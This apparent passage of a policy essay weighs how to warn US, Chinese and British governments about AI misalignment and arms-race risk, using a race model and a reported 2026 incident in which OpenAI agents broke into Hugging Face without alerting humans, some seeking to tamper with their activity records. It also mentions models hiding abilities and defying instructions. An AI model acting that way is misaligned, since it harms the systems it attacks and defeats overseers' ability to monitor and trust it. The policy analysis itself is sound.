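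These figures are good evidence that a few people can get legislators to take a public position, but weaker evidence that they changed legislators' beliefs. Nobody measured what the legislators thought beforehand, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message. Signing also commits a legislator to very little. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law. Britain, unlike the United States, also has no lead in AI to give up.

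One legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem. A good answer is to help the government find out for itself what AI systems are doing. Toner (2026) writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no policy in force that July would have required OpenAI to tell any government that its models had broken into another company. Toner suggests repeating companies' pre-release tests, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal models. Later, officials could work inside AI companies as bank examiners do inside large banks.

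This would give a state evaluation body, such as CAISI in Washington or the AI Security Institute in London, its own evidence of misalignment. Ministers could then hear about dangerous behaviour from civil servants rather than from a company with a commercial interest. *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* cites Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but expected people to rally as it grew. Governments can't do that in time if only the companies have the evidence.

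### What American labs could show China

Toner's advice to show China honestly what American labs observe has already been tried on a small scale. On 26 August 2026, two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI published its own report the same day. Both came with Chinese translations, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking problems, some of them impossible. None of the agents alerted a human to what they were doing, and METR found that at least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the records of their activity.

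Three days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, drew heavily on the two reports and told its readers that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, this can affect policy because Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and feed them into the regulatory process.

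However, people may draw the wrong lesson from what is published. State-led accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, promoted the fact that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack, which makes it easy to conclude that only American AI is dangerous. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to open with a technical briefing on the attack because a meeting allows follow-up questions. But the right people have to attend. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls.

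A leading state has a selfish reason to inform its rival about the danger. In the earlier example, where the leader was ahead by 0.3, correcting the laggard's view would cut the leader's own chance of causing a disaster from 65% to 40%.

The Center for American Progress also wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control, and thinks the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not. Chinese labs would be less likely to lose control of their models, and everyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model would benefit from the improvements. But publishing could also help competitors, because some alignment research improves products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger without that training. The method, which began partly as alignment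 research, made ChatGPT possible. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would help a competitor much less, so they are the safest to publish first.

### Does a warning attract racers?

People who worry about AI have long feared that governments would hear how powerful it could become and miss the danger. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. One type, the "attention hazard", arises when somebody draws attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Warnings about AI carry this hazard because they can also make AI look like a bigger prize.

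The philosopher David Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) quotes this story and asks whether anyone should discuss AI arms races in public, since governments might start racing sooner. It cautiously favours public discussion, because films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar and governments can't verify limits on a technology they don't understand. Governments that think about the problem decades in advance also have time to negotiate before they lose much ground. On the web forum LessWrong, the essay's author said they had checked privately with other people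 before posting it, and wanted careful agreement before anyone took the idea to governments.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, recalls that two leaders of the movement accepted, when he asked them in 2013, that their campaign might speed up AI. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this. He thinks it did speed AI up. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by the institute now called MIRI, and warnings about superintelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI. He predicts that a US government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes rather than stop it. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, similarly blames predictions of imminent AGI for the government's attempts to seize the technology.

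The worry was at least partly justified for companies, as OpenAI's founding emails show, but the evidence about governments is weaker. China's leaders turned from controlling AI to catching up after ChatGPT appeared, and its success probably did more to change their minds than any warning. Governments also do not always pursue a weapon once they understand it. Nixon gave up biological weapons, although he did so more than 25 years after the American programme began, which is partly Landau-Taylor's point.

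Staying quiet can't prevent a race that both governments already discuss in public. But speaking up could still intensify it, because a state can race to build better chatbots and drones without trying to build superintelligence. In an interview with Robert Wiblin before the July attacks, Toner said she saw little evidence that China's leaders expected AGI soon. Convincing them that AGI would decide the balance of power might make them compete much harder.

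The race model gives an idea of how much harder states would have to compete before a warning did more harm than good. In the example with the lead of 0.3, an accurate briefing makes the race safer if the laggard's enmity stays at 0.5. But if learning what AI could do also raises that enmity above about 0.86, the briefing makes the race more dangerous.

A comment by Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, shows how a warning can have this effect. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the type of risk Americans were debating, and quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Xu may have meant only that the debate was premature in China, but he treated a warning about danger as a sign that China was falling behind.

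Not warning a state is risky too. Shulman (2011) expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk to be the most likely to take the lead. If only cautious governments hear the warning, the others may pull ahead. The sensible compromise is to brief the less worried state as well, and to focus the briefing on what developers can't control rather than on what the winner might gain.

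### Who can warn a sceptical government?

An official who discounts the danger has usually heard about it from someone with a stake in the matter. After the Hugging Face attack, one sceptic told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that it was basically a marketing pitch for OpenAI's models. Platformer called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days. The sceptic was wrong about the attack, but people will keep distrusting a company that needs investors when it announces how powerful its models are.

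American labs have even less credibility in China. On 30 August the state broadcaster's commentary channel published the attack on Anthropic that set out China's conditions for talks. According to ChinaTalk, the writer accepted that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and called this lack of self-doubt the greatest danger. More proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer that complaint, because Beijing objects to an American company deciding what counts as safe.

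Some Chinese engineers who expect AI to become very powerful also distrust American labs. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who thinks that within a year AI may do his specialised work as well as he does. He continues his work because other companies would build the same systems without him. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply, so he wants Chinese labs to keep up.

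The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a biased adviser can be very informative when the advice goes against the bias. Someone who always favours limits on AI reveals little by asking for another. Jake Sullivan is more persuasive in Washington because he spent four years trying to keep America ahead. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he describes the threat of a "powerful, misaligned AI system" that pursues aims its creators never intended, and calls for direct talks between the two governments. The same record makes him suspect in Beijing, since he oversaw the first chip controls. He writes that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that it took over a year to agree one sentence about nuclear weapons.

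China's leaders would have more reason to believe their own scientists, such as Zheng Nanning, who has already briefed the Politburo, and even more reason to believe a Chinese lab that reported misbehaviour by its own model. The China AI Safety and Development Association could collect such reports, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and the association's influence at home was uncertain.

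A warning that a listener can check doesn't require much trust in the speaker. If METR published a test in which an American model hides its abilities, Chinese engineers could run the same test on an Alibaba model. If that model also hid its abilities, its makers could no longer treat the problem as an American one. If it didn't, they would have fair reason to doubt that the warning applied to them, at least until their models improved.

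### Threats to the regime and untrustworthy insiders

Officials may take an unfamiliar danger more seriously if it resembles one they already fear. The Center for American Progress suggests appealing to the Chinese Communist Party's interest in its own survival, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. This argument is accurate, and it doesn't require Beijing to accept American values.

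The warning might also lead officials to the wrong remedy, such as more tests of political obedience, which a misaligned model could pass. The argument works better with an example of a model that gives all the right answers and then acts against its instructions. The American equivalent would be to describe misalignment as a threat to the president's command of the armed forces. That might persuade officials like Hegseth, but they might then demand a model that never refuses an order, and such a model could still carry out an order in ways its commander would forbid.

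Comparing an AI agent to an untrustworthy insider leads to better precautions. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, made this comparison after the July attacks. ChinaTalk quotes his advice to treat every agent as "a potential insider threat with restricted privileges", monitor everything it does and use automatic circuit breakers. Security officials in both countries already guard against disloyal colleagues in much the same way.

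The insider comparison misleads officials if they start looking for whoever recruited the insider. A counterintelligence officer may search for a foreign backdoor, find none, and declare a Chinese-made model loyal. Advice from Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, shows how easily people can confuse misalignment with foreign threats. He wants strict limits on what agents can reach, which would help against misalignment, and models that Chinese companies can run and control on their own computers. Local control protects a company's secrets from a foreign supplier, but it doesn't change what a model has learned to do. Whoever uses the comparison should add that this insider isn't working for a foreign power, and that another copy of the model would have the same problem.

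### Reassuring a government that is already afraid

A state that accepts that the risk is real also needs evidence that its rival will pause. In the two-state game, a state that sees only a 10% chance of its rival pausing keeps racing unless it perceives a risk above 91%. If inspections or other evidence raise that estimate to 60%, the state pauses when it perceives a risk above about 63%. Evidence of the rival's restraint could therefore change the decision of a government that already puts the risk at 70%, while another briefing on the danger would do little.

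The Center for American Progress argues that talks about slowing down don't require mutual trust, only that both sides understand how severe the danger is. That is true of talks, but a slowdown also requires each side to expect the other to stop. It would help if the two countries followed the think tank's proposals to define in advance which threats would make them slow down, and to compare how each uses testing and restrictions. The alert channel agreed in September could carry some of this information, but it doesn't let either side check what the other reports.

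AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons were. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles, but it is difficult to count algorithms or establish what they can do. Governments may have to start with steps that are worth taking even if the rival does nothing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a modest version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". Requiring Chinese models to be tested for deception would make China safer whatever Washington did, and would also be a costly signal that Beijing takes the danger seriously.

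### Letting a careful leader win first

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). He took misalignment seriously and wanted a comfortable American lead so that the government could use part of it to work on safety during the most dangerous stage.

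This strategy assumes that the leader will recognise that stage and be willing to slow down. American officials in 2026 seldom gave reason to expect either. Trump promised never to stifle AI, and the government relied on voluntary pledges to deal with misalignment. A state that discounts the danger may use a two-year lead to get further ahead. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, challenges advocates of racing to explain what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two, since its rivals will catch up if it does nothing.

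Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that a lead is useful whatever officials believe today. He expected the government to take superintelligence far more seriously as AI became more powerful, and a frightened government can slow down if it has a lead but may feel unable to without one. That is a good reason to protect an existing lead, but not to race faster. Bostrom similarly suggests in his paper on information hazards that a country with a large military advantage may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead, since its discoveries will eventually leak to its rivals.

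### Relying on deterrence

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a different strategy. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that it alone controlled, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

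Deterrence requires each state to believe that a rival's AI project could threaten its survival, and to know that the rival sees the same threat in its project. A government that sees AI as a way to make factories more productive won't threaten war over a data centre or expect a rival to do so, so it could mistake sabotage for an unprovoked attack. The danger is greatest when only one side thinks superintelligence is near.

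An advantage of this strategy is that it doesn't require anyone to believe in misalignment. Defence ministries find it much easier to imagine a rival with an overwhelming weapon than a machine with the wrong goal. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises predictions of a decisive AI advantage but accepts that American defence thinkers widely share fears of one. Deterrence might therefore restrain two governments even if both dismiss the lab leaders' warnings.

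A state that fears only a rival's victory will watch for signs that the rival is winning. It may ignore a careless project that seems too small to change the balance of power, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face didn't need that much power to escape. Deterrence could prevent some of the most dangerous projects, but it gives a government little reason to check its own models for misalignment.

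### Persuading states not to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's. They describe supporters' view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They object that racing makes catastrophe more likely, that winning may not bring complete domination, and that a country can influence whether its rival races.

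Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends on how much risk officials see. Suppose that any race, even by one country alone, may end in a catastrophe that gives both countries a payoff of 0. Racing while the other country holds back is then better than mutual restraint until the perceived chance of catastrophe passes 25%. They warn against putting weight on the exact payoffs, but whatever the exact numbers, an official who thinks the danger is slight will still want to race.

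The argument for mutual restraint can still persuade an official who doubts misalignment in particular, because it rests on five separate dangers. These are takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a war to stop a rival from building it, a gradual breakdown of society under repeated shocks, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems that do what they are told. If racing created an independent 6% chance of each, the combined risk would be about 27%, just enough to make mutual restraint the better choice.

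An official who left out misalignment would put the combined risk from the other dangers at about 22% and prefer to race. Those dangers can still bring a sceptical government close to restraint, and they may be easier to discuss with generals and party leaders. But a government that slows down only because it fears war may speed up again once it feels safe from attack, without having made its AI any easier to control.
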